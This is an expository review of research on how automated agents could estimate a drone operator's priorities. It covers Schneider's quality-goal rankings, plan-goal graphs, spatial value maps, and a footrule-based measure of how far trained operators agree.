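# Estimating a human operator's intent in human-automation teams, and the role of shared mental models

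## Operators, automation and the need to know what the operator wants

Human-automation teaming is the study of how people and machines work on a shared task when each depends on what the other does. The person is usually a trained operator, who directs the automation and is responsible for the task. The automation increasingly consists of agents, which are software or machines that choose for themselves how to carry out part of the work. Some researchers in the field study whether agents could work out what the operator wants, and how the operator wants it done, without waiting for detailed instructions.

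When a commander orders a drone crew to watch a target, the steps are much the same every time: find the target, confirm its identity, set up a flight pattern, keep the target in view and report. But how the crew flies can vary. Schneider (2020), in *Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams*, compares two versions of the mission. Against an adversary who can detect the aircraft, the crew might fly fast so that the aircraft can maneuver and survive, at a height and distance that still let the crew see enough in a single pass. Against a less capable adversary, the crew might fly slowly to save fuel and watch for longer, staying just high and far enough away that people on the ground are unlikely to see or hear the aircraft.

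The mission is why the crew is flying, and it tends to change only when somebody outside the crew, such as the commander, changes it. The current step is what the crew is doing, and it changes quickly. The crew's priorities, such as whether survival matters more than saving fuel, determine how it wants the step done, and they change with the situation. Schneider calls the things to achieve functional goals and the priorities quality goals. An autopilot ordered to circle the target has a functional goal, but the order doesn't specify whether it should burn extra fuel to stay fast. Schneider writes that when someone asks operators how they carry out such steps, they invariably answer that it depends.

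### Intent

Intent, as used here, covers what the operator has committed to achieving, why, and how they want it done. The idea of commitment comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Schneider adopts his definition of intentions as "relatively stable pro-attitudes that function as inputs to further practical reasoning", where a pro-attitude is any state of mind that favors some course of action. Wanting something very much is not enough, because intention, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains Bratman's view, "is not merely predominant desire".

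Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* describes a traveler who intends to fly home on Sunday evening. This intention requires the traveler to decide how to get to the airport. Together with the traveler's other plans, it also rules out some options, such as the afternoon limousine, which would clash with meeting a friend. The traveler compares the remaining options, a cab and a bus, on speed, convenience and cost, but reconsiders flying home only if something gives a reason to. People who constantly reconsidered all their plans would get little use out of planning, and nobody could arrange to meet them. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) applied the idea to artificial agents with limited resources, in a design where a major purpose of plans is to limit how much further reasoning the agent has to do.

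Bratman's account of intention fits drone operators less closely than the shared definition suggests. The traveler intends to fly home, and weighs speed, convenience and cost in deciding how to do so. An operator's ranking of fuel economy against maneuverability looks more like that weighing than like the intention. Bratman's reasons for expecting intentions to be stable therefore do not automatically apply to priorities, and Schneider has to assume separately that priorities stay the same until something disturbs the situation, and then shift. Bratman's account also suggests how that assumption could fail. Bratman argues that it is often reasonable to stick with a plan after circumstances have changed, because reconsidering takes time and upsets other plans. If operators treat their priorities the same way, they will sometimes keep them after the situation has changed, and a program that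 infers priorities from the situation will predict the shift too early.

### Mental models, private and shared

Human teammates often anticipate each other's wishes without asking, and the standard explanation is that they share mental models. A mental model is a person's internal picture of how a system, task or teammate works. People use these models to explain and predict, even when the models are poor. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a literature review, describes how people simplify their models as far as they can without losing too much performance. It repeats an old example of users who clear a calculator many more times than necessary, a habit that works even though it rests on poor understanding.

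A shared mental model is the part of these pictures that team members have in common. Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse proposed the idea in 1993 as a way to study team training. In their account, which Lim and Klein (2006) also summarize, a team is most likely to be effective if its members share models of the equipment, the task, their teammates and how the team interacts. A year earlier, Rouse, Cannon-Bowers and Salas had sorted the same kind of knowledge by subject (system, task or team) and by whether it concerns what, how or why. Rouse and colleagues use "how" to mean a task's procedures and methods, whereas Schneider uses it to mean the priorities that determine which method to use today.

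Shared models matter most where there is little time to talk. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) place military and medical teams at one end of a spectrum because their members do tightly linked, time-sensitive work and have to anticipate one another. They place software designers and management consultants at the other end. In a field study of 71 military combat teams, Lim and Klein found that teams whose members had similar models of the task and of teamwork performed better.

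Similar models can be wrong in similar ways, so researchers often measure accuracy alongside similarity. For estimating intent, though, similarity is what matters, because mistakes that all operators make are just as predictable as sound judgments they all make. Schneider aims to represent the operator's priorities whether or not they suit the situation, on the view that the operator is in charge and that correcting the operator is a different job.

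### What coordination costs the operator

Teammates coordinate explicitly when they communicate mainly to synchronize their actions. They coordinate implicitly when they anticipate what a teammate will do, based on words or behavior that had some other purpose, and adjust. In Schneider's examples, a drone pilot coordinates explicitly by telling the sensor operator to verify that they are approaching the river on the map. If the pilot leans forward and switches from preset waypoints to manual flying without sending a message, a sensor operator who knows the pilot can still infer what the pilot intends.

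Either way, somebody has to coordinate the actions. Schneider describes how the sender and receiver of a message divide that work at the two extremes. The entries below are reasoned estimates based on earlier writing about team communication, not measurements.

| Work | Explicit: sender | Explicit: receiver | Implicit: sender | Implicit: receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what the receiver should do | Full | None | Partial | Partial |
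| Composing or understanding messages | Full | Partial | Critical messages only | Critical messages only |
| Sending or receiving messages | Full | Full | Critical messages only | Critical messages only |

A sender who coordinates explicitly must also keep track of what the receiver has understood. Schneider recounts an incident in which a pilot, while climbing, received clearance to a lower altitude and commanded the autopilot to descend. The autopilot entered a mode that holds vertical speed, as it was programmed to do in that situation, and the aircraft kept climbing until it violated its clearance. The pilot knew where the aircraft was and where it should go, but not how the autopilot would interpret the command.

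An operator can manage one autopilot, but the two-person crew of an MQ-9 Reaper drone already looks after an autopilot, a route planner, sensor tracking, health monitoring and other systems. Each new agent is another receiver to instruct and keep track of. Implicit coordination moves part of this work to the receivers. This is reasonable between people and very attractive to an operator whose receivers are machines, as long as the machines correctly anticipate what the operator wants.

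The main objection to estimating an operator's intent comes from Chris Miller, whom Schneider cites. Miller argued in 2017 that automatic recognition of intent is prone to error and leads to miscommunication between people and their agents. He would rather give operators a small vocabulary of "plays" so that they can state their plans quickly but explicitly. Research on human teams gives this some support. A meta-analysis of 150 studies found that communication helps team performance, and people fall back on explicit coordination when teammates stop behaving as they expect. Schneider proposes that operators continue to state explicitly what to do by calling a play. Executing the play well may still require knowing how the operator wants it done, so the agents estimate this from circumstances they can often observe for themselves. The operator can inspect the estimate and overrule it.

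That division seems sensible, but the proposal then depends on how accurate the estimate is. Miller's objection still applies unless the agents are right often enough that correcting them takes less effort than instructing them would have.

### One estimate for everyone in the role

The program that does the inferring, from data about the situation and the operator's actions, is the estimator. A designer could build one for each operator, at the price of collecting data on every new person and starting again whenever the crew changes. Schneider hopes to avoid this, and the reasoning runs as follows:

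1. Operators who train alike and share experience develop similar mental models.
2. Operators with similar mental models have similar priorities in similar situations.
3. If priorities are similar enough, a program can estimate them for a role, such as drone pilot, instead of person by person.

Each step is an empirical claim and needs its own test, because each could fail while the others held.

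The claim about training is plausible but incomplete. People arrive with very different models, depending on their education, past experience and personality. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* reports that researchers do not fully understand how those models converge. Inaccurate models can also be hard to correct. A common syllabus makes people's models more similar, but the size of that effect needs to be measured.

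A mental model is long-lasting knowledge, which an operator applies to whatever they have noticed to rank their priorities at a given minute. Two operators with identical models may rank their goals differently because one of them missed a radio call. They may also notice all the same things but weigh a risk differently, which seems most likely when the situation is rare or ambiguous and training offers no settled answer. Agreement in routine situations is therefore weak evidence that operators will agree in unusual ones.

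Priorities must also change with the situation, and those changes must show up in data the agents can read. If every operator ranked the goals in the same order from takeoff to landing, a fixed list could replace the estimator.

Estimating intent by role depends on what counts as "similar enough". An estimate for the role will be roughly right for most operators if their rankings vary loosely around a common one, but if the operators split into two groups, it could be a compromise that describes neither. Schneider accepts that designers would have to fall back on operator-specific methods if operators did not agree sufficiently. If estimating by role works, the benefit is considerable, because engineers could develop agents without knowing who the individual operators will be.

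### From cockpit assistants to current teams

Cockpit assistants of the 1980s and 1990s, such as the Pilot's Associate, already inferred a pilot's goals from flight data and control inputs. They worked in research demonstrations but never gained wide acceptance. Agents have since gained more freedom of action, which makes understanding the operator's intent more important. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, observe that a pilot sets an autopilot much as one might pick a floor in an elevator, but would probably recoil at flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone instead of a trusted wingman. They conclude that teams that work this closely need shared mental models and information about intent.

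The field was still unsettled in 2025 and 2026. In *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025) list role allocation and scalable benchmarking among its key challenges. In *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) find mixed evidence that people and AI together outperform either alone, much of it from laboratory studies, small deployments and early prototypes. They mostly use "shared mental models" to mean the person's understanding of the AI. Schneider complained in 2020 that research focused heavily on this and paid far less attention to the machine's understanding of the person.

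Schneider tried to fill the gap at the US Air Force Institute of Technology by putting seven experienced drone operators through three simulated missions, pausing at intervals so that they could rank their priorities. Two journal papers followed. *Assessing Quality Goal Rankings as a Method for Communicating Operator Intent* (Schneider, Miller and McGuirl, 2023) covers the rankings, and Schneider's *Estimating Operationalized Intent using Random Forests* describes a program that tries to predict them.

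## Choosing what the automation should estimate

Designers have to decide how to represent the operator's intent before they collect data, because an estimator can only produce what that representation allows. Most have chosen to represent it as the operator's next goal or action. Schneider tabulated 21 earlier efforts to estimate intent, in fields from helicopter cockpits to search engines. Thirteen dealt only with what the person was doing or would do next. Six combined this with how the person wanted it done, one dealt only with how, and one dealt with why.

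Researchers have developed four representations of operator intent in enough detail to compare them: graphs of goals and plans, rankings of priorities, layered descriptions that run from the operator's view of the situation down to the controls, and maps of the places that matter to the operator.

### Graphs of goals and plans

The Pilot's Associate, the US Air Force's cockpit assistant, used rules that linked a pilot's actions to plans and plans to goals. The researcher Norman Geddes called this kind of structure a plan-goal graph. A program works up the graph from actions to goals. For example, selecting a weapon and turning toward a target may both belong to an attack plan, which may serve a larger mission goal.

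Chris Miller, who later argued against recognizing intent automatically, describes the US Army's helicopter version in *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (1999). The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate was a five-year, $80 million program. Its engineers modeled essentially every task a crew could perform in the aircraft, including alternative ways to do each one, and each mission had its own network of tasks before takeoff. In flight, the software marked tasks as active or complete based on the crew's actions and outside events. If the crew did something that didn't fit the mission plan, the software looked for another plan that would explain it. This was useful when the crew came under small-arms fire, which the helicopter's sensors couldn't detect. The software could compare the pilot's evasive maneuvers, weapon movements and radio calls with stored templates and infer that the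 crew had met an enemy. The map display could then drop navigation symbols to make room for threats.

Miller thinks organizing the system around tasks works well because helicopter operations follow procedures closely. Doctrine covers most situations, and pilots train in it extensively. The approach is still in use. In *Towards Intelligent Companion Systems in General Aviation*, Jamakatel, Bercher and colleagues (2023) apply hierarchical plan and goal recognition to ultralight aircraft and find it fast enough to run in real time.

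The main drawback is that somebody has to write the rules and keep them correct. Rouse and Hammer, in *Assessing the Impact of Modeling Limits on Intelligent Systems*, describe how engineers did this for the displays of the Pilot's Associate. The engineers designed the structure first and had experts fill in paper forms to fit it. The result needed considerable restructuring before it performed adequately, and the engineers rarely asked the experts whether the restructured version still made sense. Later, they often didn't write down the experts' comments, so the only record of a comment was the correction it led to.

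Rouse and Hammer list ten ways such a model can be wrong. The model can be incomplete, inaccurate, incorrect, or at the wrong level of detail for the available data. Its inputs and outputs can each take unanticipated values, leave out something relevant, or include something irrelevant. In one of their examples, a program reasons about an aircraft's landing gear but doesn't represent the circuit for the gear light. When a sensor in that circuit fails, the program wrongly concludes that the gear isn't locked. Checking the rules for contradictions wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the rules can be consistent and still leave out part of the aircraft.

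Schneider adds that a plan-goal graph is sensitive to changes in the aircraft or its operations, so engineers have to retest it after each one. The graph is also opaque to the operator and to other agents, though this criticism fits the early systems better than the helicopter one, where four small buttons showed the crew which tasks the program had inferred and let them substitute others. But the buttons didn't show the priorities behind those tasks, and that omission is Schneider's more serious objection. Designers of these graphs assume that operators want to achieve their goals by the methods in the graph. Rouse and Hammer observe that trained, experienced people commonly differ in their preferences and seldom have incorrect models of the world they work in. If so, a program could correctly identify a pilot's plan and still misjudge how the pilot wanted it carried out.

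### Rankings of priorities, with constraints

Schneider's model covers only the operator's priorities, which it represents as a list of quality goals in order of importance and a list of execution constraints. Designers fix the goals in advance, and only their order changes during a mission. A constraint's status is "normal" when it isn't currently limiting any agent, "enforced" when it is, and "overridden" when the operator has told the agents to ignore it. Operators can override soft constraints but not hard ones. "Do not descend below the minimum safe altitude" has to be soft because the aircraft must descend below that altitude to land.

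A single program, the intent agent, estimates each operator's priorities and sends the same ranking to every other agent. This prevents the autopilot from flying slowly to save fuel while the route planner picks the fastest route. Each agent's designers still decide what a ranking means for that agent's task, so separate companies can build agents around a shared list of goals.

Some evidence from human teams suggests that priorities are a good way to convey intent. *Defining "Soldier Intent" in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context* (Holder, 2017) describes a 2007 experiment by Winner and colleagues on statements of a commander's intent. Some statements prescribed courses of action, while others gave priorities, in terms such as risk and cost, that subordinates could use to choose their own. People who received the priorities interpreted the commander's intent more similarly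 and adapted better.

Holder also describes a field experiment by Shattuck, which suggests that an ordinary statement of intent leaves much open. Company commanders received news that their mission had become impossible, or that they had completed it early, and explained what they would do next. The battalion commanders who had written their orders judged that 17 of the 32 responses matched their intent, but on closer examination six of the 17 were not very good matches. How long the two officers had worked together made no significant difference. The people who received the orders in both experiments could fill gaps from their own military experience. An agent would have less to draw on, and an estimator has the harder job of working out priorities that nobody has stated.

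*Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation* describes a similar design, an assistant that helps airline crews choose a new route or destination in bad weather. The pilot tells the assistant what to favor, such as passenger comfort, the airline's profitability or a manageable mental workload for the crew, and it looks for the best option on that basis.

### Six levels of intent

A ranking doesn't explain why the operator has those priorities. Lundberg and Johansson's Joint Control Framework, a scheme for describing how people control automated systems, divides control into six levels, and some researchers use these to describe intent as a whole. Maben, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intent-Aware Human-Robot Teaming*, apply them to search and rescue:

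| Level | What it covers | Example from search and rescue |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Frames | What the operator takes the situation to be | The current understanding of the mission |
| 5. Effects | Goals | Rescue the survivor, avoid the obstacle |
| 4. Values | Trade-offs and limits on performance | Safety of the vehicle, priority of the survivor |
| 3. Generic | Standard plans for common situations | A search pattern, an avoidance maneuver |
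| 2. Implementation | Control actions | Accelerating, braking, steering |
| 1. Physical | Objects and physical limits | Terrain, camera feed, commands to the vehicle |

Quality goals and execution constraints both belong roughly at the level of values. The labels can be confusing, because Maben and colleagues put what Schneider calls "how" under "what" and use "how" only for the two lowest levels.

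Researchers in Sweden used the six levels to describe what an unmanned wingman would need to understand about a fighter pilot. They began with eight published documents on unmanned aircraft operations, then interviewed seven experts, four of them fighter pilots, for an hour each. The interviewer narrated a reconnaissance mission set around 2040, and the experts played the pilot, explained their choices, and drew and moved objects on large sheets of paper. The researchers sorted the material into the six levels and traced which choices served which goals. The experts responded similarly when a ground operator handed control of the wingman to the pilot. They treated the handover as critical to safety, located the wingman from its flight plan, confirmed its identity and condition, probably by radio, and then followed a standard procedure. Their intentions differed more when the data link to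 the wingman failed, partly because they framed the event differently.

The method suits the early stages of design because it shows which goals a priority serves and where two operators differ. But interviews reveal what experts think they would do, which may differ from what they do under pressure. The resulting models are also static, though intent can change within minutes. The Swedish researchers did not build a program to estimate intent.

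Maben and colleagues have built a simulator to collect the missing data. An operator directs one drone and one ground vehicle while the software logs camera choices, sensor use, route decisions and driving commands. In their worked example, the operator sees a survivor through the ground vehicle's camera and approaches slowly, checking for other casualties with heat sensors, then speeds up once the path looks clear. When debris appears, the operator backs away and, to save time, commits to another route without the drone's help. A closer look suggests the debris is dangerous, so the operator puts stability ahead of speed and steers around it.

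An estimator of priorities should detect the change from speed to stability, which affects how the vehicle moves. The decision not to use the drone would be much harder to detect, because a log would show only that no command was given. The example illustrates how to describe intent after the fact. Researchers at Lund are still developing a program that estimates it as probabilities. A designer who adopts all six levels will also need to estimate far more than a ranking of priorities, and the upper levels are the furthest from anything a sensor can record.

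### Maps of what the operator values

In some tasks, the operator cares mainly about where the automation goes. Ray, Pandey and Ahmed (2026), in *Data sparse inference of operator spatial reward models in uncertain environments*, represent intent as a map that gives every place a value. They designed the map for drone searches in the mountains, where a team leader may care about trails, streams, a sheltered valley or an area that nobody has searched.

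Their system divides the map into cells. It scores each cell on how close it is to six kinds of feature: roads, trails, structures, water bodies, tree cover and the channels where water flows. The closeness score is exp(−*d*/*c*), where *d* is the distance to the nearest such feature and *c* is the width of a cell. With cells 100 meters wide, a cell 100 meters from a trail scores about 0.37 for trails, and one 300 meters away scores about 0.05. The value of the cell is then a weighted sum:

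value = (weight of trails × closeness to trails) + (weight of streams × closeness to streams) + …

Operators can add terms by sketching an area and giving an instruction such as "Go north of the neighborhood". They can also mark features as priorities and individual points as places to visit or avoid. The program infers the weights from these inputs. Before any points are marked, the expected weight is 0 for an ordinary map feature, 1.5 for an area named in an instruction, and 6 for anything marked as a priority. The program assumes that operators are more likely to mark a cell as worth visiting if it is more valuable, but that they sometimes make mistakes. A route planner can add the resulting values to the objective it already maximizes.

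Ray and colleagues tested the system with ten public safety experts, who planned a search for an overdue backpacker across 39 square kilometers of Colorado wilderness. They compared it with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people value from the routes they choose. The system took 1.7 seconds on average instead of 14 and needed under 2 percent as many points from the user. It also matched the experts' ratings of 21 locations more closely.

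The program's agreement with the experts was modest. When the experts ranked features from a prepared list, the overlap with the program's ranking averaged 0.43 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.39 for inverse reinforcement learning. When they had to name the important features themselves, the overlap fell to 0.18, partly because they named few features and some misunderstood the question. Only ten experts took part, and they had less than an hour of practice, so the comparison is better evidence about speed and effort than about how accurate such maps could become.

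A map shows where to look, and its weights show how strongly the operator cares about each place. The current system can't represent the order in which to visit places, and a value for each place doesn't specify whether the drone should fly fast or quietly when it gets there. For a crew that already knows its target and has called a play, the remaining decisions are mostly about how the drone should fly, so a ranking of priorities is more useful to estimate. A search team might reasonably want both the map and the ranking.

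### From the work to a list of goals

The designer of a ranking has to decide which items to include. Schneider starts with goal-directed task analysis, an established method for finding out what people need to know to do their jobs. The analyst writes down the overall goal of the work and divides it into functional goals, then identifies the decisions each goal requires and the information each decision requires.

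Schneider adds two kinds of link. The first connects each quality goal to the functional goals whose execution it could affect. In the drone study, searching effectively mattered when the crew was looking for a target but not when it was attacking one. The second connects each piece of information to the data elements that supply it. For instance, many of a drone pilot's decisions depend on how the aircraft is positioned, which the system can find in its records of the aircraft's speed, altitude, heading, bank angle, holding pattern location and flight plan. If designers can't find any data that informs the decisions a quality goal affects, they have little reason to expect a program to estimate that goal's rank.

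The raw material comes from documents, observation, and interviews with operators and the engineers who build the agents. Operators can explain what they trade off and what they call it, while the engineers know which trade-offs the agents can make. Schneider recommends that both groups define the goals together, with specialists in cognitive engineering leading the discussion. This should avoid part of the trouble that Rouse and Hammer found in the Pilot's Associate, where engineers reworked the experts' knowledge largely on their own.

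Each candidate goal then has to pass six tests:

1. At least one agent can do some task differently when the goal becomes more or less important.
2. At least one operator understands the goal and can say how important it is.
3. The agents' designers can turn it into something that a program can calculate.
4. An agent can pursue it to a greater or lesser degree, instead of only switching it on or off.
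5. Agents can go against it when something else matters more.
6. Operators can tell it apart from the other goals on the list.

Saving fuel easily passes the first five tests. An autopilot can fly slower, pilots talk about fuel, engineers can calculate how fast the aircraft burns it, and a crew under threat will willingly waste some. Whether it passes the sixth depends on what else is on the list. If the list includes "Maximize Time on Station" (staying in the air near the target for as long as possible), saving fuel nearly duplicates it.

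Schneider reviewed documents and interviewed current drone pilots to identify nine goals for the two most common missions, surveillance and close air support. Several of these goals conflict. Staying on station longer requires saving fuel, but "Maximize Maneuverability" and "Time on Target" (arriving at a set time) can both require burning more. "Maximize Reattack Opportunity" affects the aircraft's altitude and its path relative to the target, but only if the crew is likely to attack.

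The nine goals passed the first test because they were relevant to what the agents on a future aircraft might do, which is a weakness. The simulator had only two agents, an autopilot and a warning system, so Schneider imagined others, including a route planner, a sensor manager and defensive systems. The study could therefore show whether operators were able to use the list, but not whether a change in the ranking would make any agent behave more helpfully.

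Schneider says there is no recommended number of goals but advises using about five to ten. With fewer than five, the agents are likely to have only a few simple modes of behavior, and a list of more than ten starts to strain the operator's working memory. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but Schneider didn't test it by comparing lists of different lengths. Each extra goal also makes the estimator's job harder, because the number of possible orders grows from 120 for five goals to 362,880 for nine.

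### Why "operate safely" fails

Schneider uses safety as an example of a goal that doesn't work, though it seems like an obvious one to list first. "Operate safely" is hard for a program to interpret and hard to separate from the other goals, since many of them affect safety. It also fails the fifth test, because nobody expects an agent to operate unsafely when something else matters more.

Schneider splits it into a hard constraint, "Do not operate above critical thresholds", which the agents must always obey, and a quality goal, "Avoid operation outside normal range". Suppose that an engine has a normal temperature range and, some way above it, a temperature at which it is likely to fail. The constraint keeps the engine below the failure temperature, and the goal guides how close to that temperature the agents should let it get. On a quiet surveillance flight, the goal ranks high, and the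 engine stays within its normal range. If the aircraft has to escape from a threat, maneuverability may rank higher, and the autopilot can then run the engine hotter, still below the failure temperature.

The Swedish interviews suggest that the split matches how pilots think. The pilots weighed safety against completing the mission and protecting information, and one said that safety would come first on a peacetime reconnaissance flight. Pilots who accept more risk in wartime are usually giving up some of their margin, which the quality goal allows, and aren't asking for an aircraft that ignores its limits. Their answers therefore need not contradict Schneider's claim that nobody would trade safety away. The two new statements don't cover everything "safely" might mean. Keeping away from other aircraft or from people on the ground would need separate constraints or goals.

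### Finding a weak goal and revising it

Some problems with the list of goals become visible only after operators have used it. Schneider found that operators in the drone study ranked one of the nine goals, "Maximize Mission Effects," near the top in most situations. Its median rank was high, and the middle half of its ranks lay close together. Such a goal does little to distinguish one situation from another. An estimator could place it near the top every time and usually be nearly right without learning anything about the situation.

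This is probably because the phrase is too broad. Almost anything a crew does is supposed to have some effect on the mission, so operators rarely had a reason to move the goal down. Schneider suggests renaming the goal "Maximize Weapon Effects". The narrower version should matter much more when the crew is preparing a strike than when it is searching for somebody.

A well-worded goal can still keep nearly the same rank if the situation hardly changes. "Maximize Custody", which means keeping track of the target, also ranked high, but the operators spent almost the whole study finding or following a target, which is central to a drone crew's job. "Maximize Time on Station" usually ranked low and came first only once. The simulated missions were short and always began with full fuel tanks, so the operators had little reason to worry about staying in the air. Rewording that goal would be a mistake.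 Researchers would first have to test it in a longer mission, or one that starts with less fuel, to judge whether its rank responds to the situation.

Designers therefore have to ask whether the missions ever gave operators a reason to change the goal's rank. If they did and the rank stayed the same, the designers can narrow or split the goal, run it through the six tests again and check its links to the functional goals. They also need to collect new rankings, because ranks are relative. Changing the meaning of one goal can shift all the others, and the old data can't show where operators would have ranked the new version. Schneider proposed the new name after the study and left the follow-up to future work, so we don't know whether the renamed goal would separate situations better.

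### What a ranking cannot express

Even a good ordered list leaves out how strongly the operator prefers one item to another. Two pilots may both rank maneuverability above time on station, though one would give up five minutes of flying time for it and the other an hour. The autopilot should treat these pilots differently, but their rankings are identical. Schneider accepts that quality goals can't fully determine what an agent should do and treats them as one input among many. The weights that Ray and colleagues use do express strength, but they require settings that the researchers had to tune by hand. Operators would also find it harder to check a set of weights than a short ordered list.

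A ranking can't show that a goal is irrelevant either. Schneider told operators to put irrelevant goals at the bottom in any order, so the order of the last few goals is sometimes arbitrary. Two operators who agree about everything that matters can therefore produce different rankings, and any measure of the divergence between them will count the difference.

A goal that nobody listed is the hardest omission to notice, because operators can always rank nine goals even if they care most about a tenth, and the data will look complete. A simple precaution is to ask operators an open question about their goals before showing them the list. When Ray and colleagues had their experts write down what mattered to them in the search, the most common answers that the system couldn't represent were peaks and ridges. Elevation data would let the system include these. One expert wrote "footprints", which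 no map database could supply.

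## Measuring how far trained operators agree

An estimate for a whole role can work only if people in that role rank their goals similarly in the same situation. Researchers have seldom measured this agreement directly. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) found few experiments that tried to quantify shared mental models between people and machines. The one they discuss in most detail relied on participants' own ratings of how good the shared model was. Because people can wrongly believe that they share a view, Srivastava and colleagues had participants and a simulated mission computer separately judge whether conditions at Mars were safe enough to attempt a landing, then checked whether their answers matched.

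A yes-or-no question gives a coarse measure, because two people who guess will match about half the time. Rankings are more informative. In *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent*, Winner, Freeman and colleagues (2007) asked participants in a simulated law enforcement task to rank possible courses of action. They used the correlation between rankings to measure how similarly people interpreted the commander's intent. Schneider had drone operators rank their priorities instead, which is closer to what an estimator would have to produce.

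### Seven operators and three missions

Schneider recruited the operators from a Michigan Air National Guard squadron and ran the study in the squadron's relaxation room in Battle Creek, before or between shifts. Seven men finished the study, four pilots and three sensor operators. Another participant dropped out, and Schneider discarded that person's data. The seven had flown drones for an average of 1,489 hours (standard deviation 558). All seven routinely flew surveillance missions. The pilots also routinely flew close air support (attacking targets near friendly troops), but the sensor operators did so infrequently.

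A pilot, a sensor operator and a mission intelligence coordinator divide the work in the participants' usual ground station. In the study, each participant controlled the whole aircraft from one simulated station with two 43-inch screens, and an experimenter acted as the coordinator. The station was new to them, so they trained on it for about an hour and could have the simulation paused if they got lost in the interface. Schneider told them that the study was about how they thought and collected no data on how well they performed.

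Each mission began with surveillance, built up to a strike and took less than 40 minutes of simulated time. Schneider assembled them from operational test scenarios and published accounts of missions that earned their crews awards.

In the first mission, the operator watches a compound. A new airspace restriction threatens both the current route and the emergency route home, so the operator has to replan before returning to the watch. A "high value individual" then leaves the compound by car and makes several stops. At the last stop, the people in the car turn hostile, and the operator receives an order to strike them.

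The second mission starts as a search for targets over a wide area. The aircraft's generator fails, and the operator resets it and resumes the search. The operator finds several targets, strikes the most important one, and then supports a crewed aircraft as it attacks another target. The crewed aircraft is lost, and the operator has to find its pilot.

In the third mission, the operator must get past a thunderstorm in time to meet a convoy, then guide it around an obstruction. The data link to the aircraft drops out briefly. When it returns, the operator follows the convoy to a crowded compound, where an enemy convoy arrives and starts a firefight. The operator strikes the enemy convoy and tracks two trucks that escape.

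Schneider analyzed all seven operators together, four pilots and three sensor operators. Of their 21 possible pairs, 12 match a pilot with a sensor operator, which matters if the estimate is meant for a single role. The four pilots form only six pairs, too few to say much about pilots alone. Combining the roles is defensible because everybody did the same job in the simulator. But the sensor operators had less experience with the strikes that every mission led up to, so some of the disagreement could reflect a difference between roles.

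### Pausing the mission to ask

Schneider designed each mission as a series of stable situations separated by disturbances, with at least three disturbances per mission. Schneider assumes that priorities hold steady between disturbances, which would let one ranking represent each stable situation. Schneider linked each planned event to the quality goals it was likely to affect, so that the disturbances would have a good chance of changing the rankings.

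The alternation comes from a method for studying team awareness, in which researchers disrupt a stable state and observe how the team responds, partly through its communication. Nobody yet knows which communication patterns would reveal an operator's priorities, so Schneider combined this method with a second one, in which researchers freeze a simulation and ask people what they know about the situation. Researchers normally blank the screens during the freeze so that people can't look up the answers, but Schneider left them on because no display showed the operator's own priorities.

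At five to seven points in each mission, the experimenter paused the simulation and the operator dragged the nine goals into an ordered list. This produced 131 rankings from about 10.3 hours of simulated flight. The experimenter timed the pauses by mission events rather than by the clock, because the operators worked at different speeds and sometimes found a target sooner by luck. In the first mission, for example, all of the operators gave their fourth ranking after the target left by car.

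Matching operators by event is much better than matching them by clock time, but still approximate. Operators gave their third ranking in that mission while the target was leaving the compound or immediately afterward. By then they had also made different choices about where to fly and look. Some of the measured disagreement may therefore come from slight differences in their situations.

### A distance between two rankings

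To compare two rankings, Schneider finds how many places apart each goal is on the two lists and adds up these gaps. Statisticians call the total Spearman's footrule, after the psychologist who used it in the early twentieth century. Schneider then scales it so that it runs from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for rankings as far apart as possible, and calls the result divergence:

divergence = 2 × (sum of absolute rank differences) / (*n*² − (*n* mod 2))

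Here *n* is the number of goals, and *n* mod 2 is 1 when *n* is odd and 0 when it is even. With nine goals, the denominator is 81 − 1 = 80, so divergence is the total gap divided by 40. If two operators' rankings are identical except that the goals in first and fifth place are swapped, each of those goals moves four places. The total gap is 8, and the divergence is 8/40 = 0.2.

| Difference between two rankings of nine goals | Total gap | Divergence | Random rankings at least this close |
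|---|---|---|---|
| Two neighboring goals swap places | 2 | 0.05 | 0.002% |
| Two separate pairs of neighbors swap places | 4 | 0.1 | 0.014% |
| First and fifth swap places | 8 | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| First and last swap places | 16 | 0.4 | 6.4% |

With nine goals, divergence moves in steps of 0.05 because the total gap is always an even number. *An Experimental (yet fully rigorous!) Study of a certain "Measure Of Disarray"* (Ekhad and Zeilberger, 2021) reproduces Noga Alon's proof of this. If some goals move up a list, others must move down by the same total number of places, so the signed gaps add up to zero. Dropping a minus sign changes the total by an even number, so the total stays even.

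Schneider considered two other common measures. Spearman's rank correlation squares each gap, so a few large moves can dominate the result. Kendall's tau counts the pairs of goals that two people put in opposite orders. Schneider saw no evidence that large moves deserved extra weight, and regarded reversed pairs as irrelevant to how operators reorder their goals. The choice between the footrule and Kendall's tau matters little, because Persi Diaconis and Ronald Graham proved that the footrule total is at least the number of reversed pairs and at most twice that number (Kumar and Vassilvitskii, 2010, *Generalized Distances between Rankings*).

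Schneider used the table's last three rows as thresholds for judging the results. A divergence below 0.1 is negligible. If the divergence is below 0.2, one operator's top goal can't be fifth or lower on another's list, and if it is below 0.4, that goal can't be last. Schneider writes that a divergence of 0.4 "represents a significant difference of perspective on the situation".

But rankings can reach 0.4 in very different ways. If two operators disagree only about one goal, which one ranks first and the other ranks last, that goal moves eight places and each of the other eight moves one, which again makes 16. They could also agree on the top goal but swap the second with the ninth and the third with the fourth. An autopilot that acted mainly on the top goal would then behave similarly for both operators. A divergence of 0.4 therefore has no single practical meaning, and Schneider couldn't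 calibrate it against the behavior of real agents because no integrated system existed to test.

### What chance would produce

Two people who rank nine goals at random have an average divergence of 2/3. Ekhad and Zeilberger give the average total gap as (*n*² − 1)/3, which is about 26.7 places for nine goals, and dividing by 40 gives 0.667. We should therefore compare observed divergences with 2/3 rather than with 1/2, the midpoint of the scale. A divergence of 0.4, for example, is 40 percent of the way from the random average to identical rankings.

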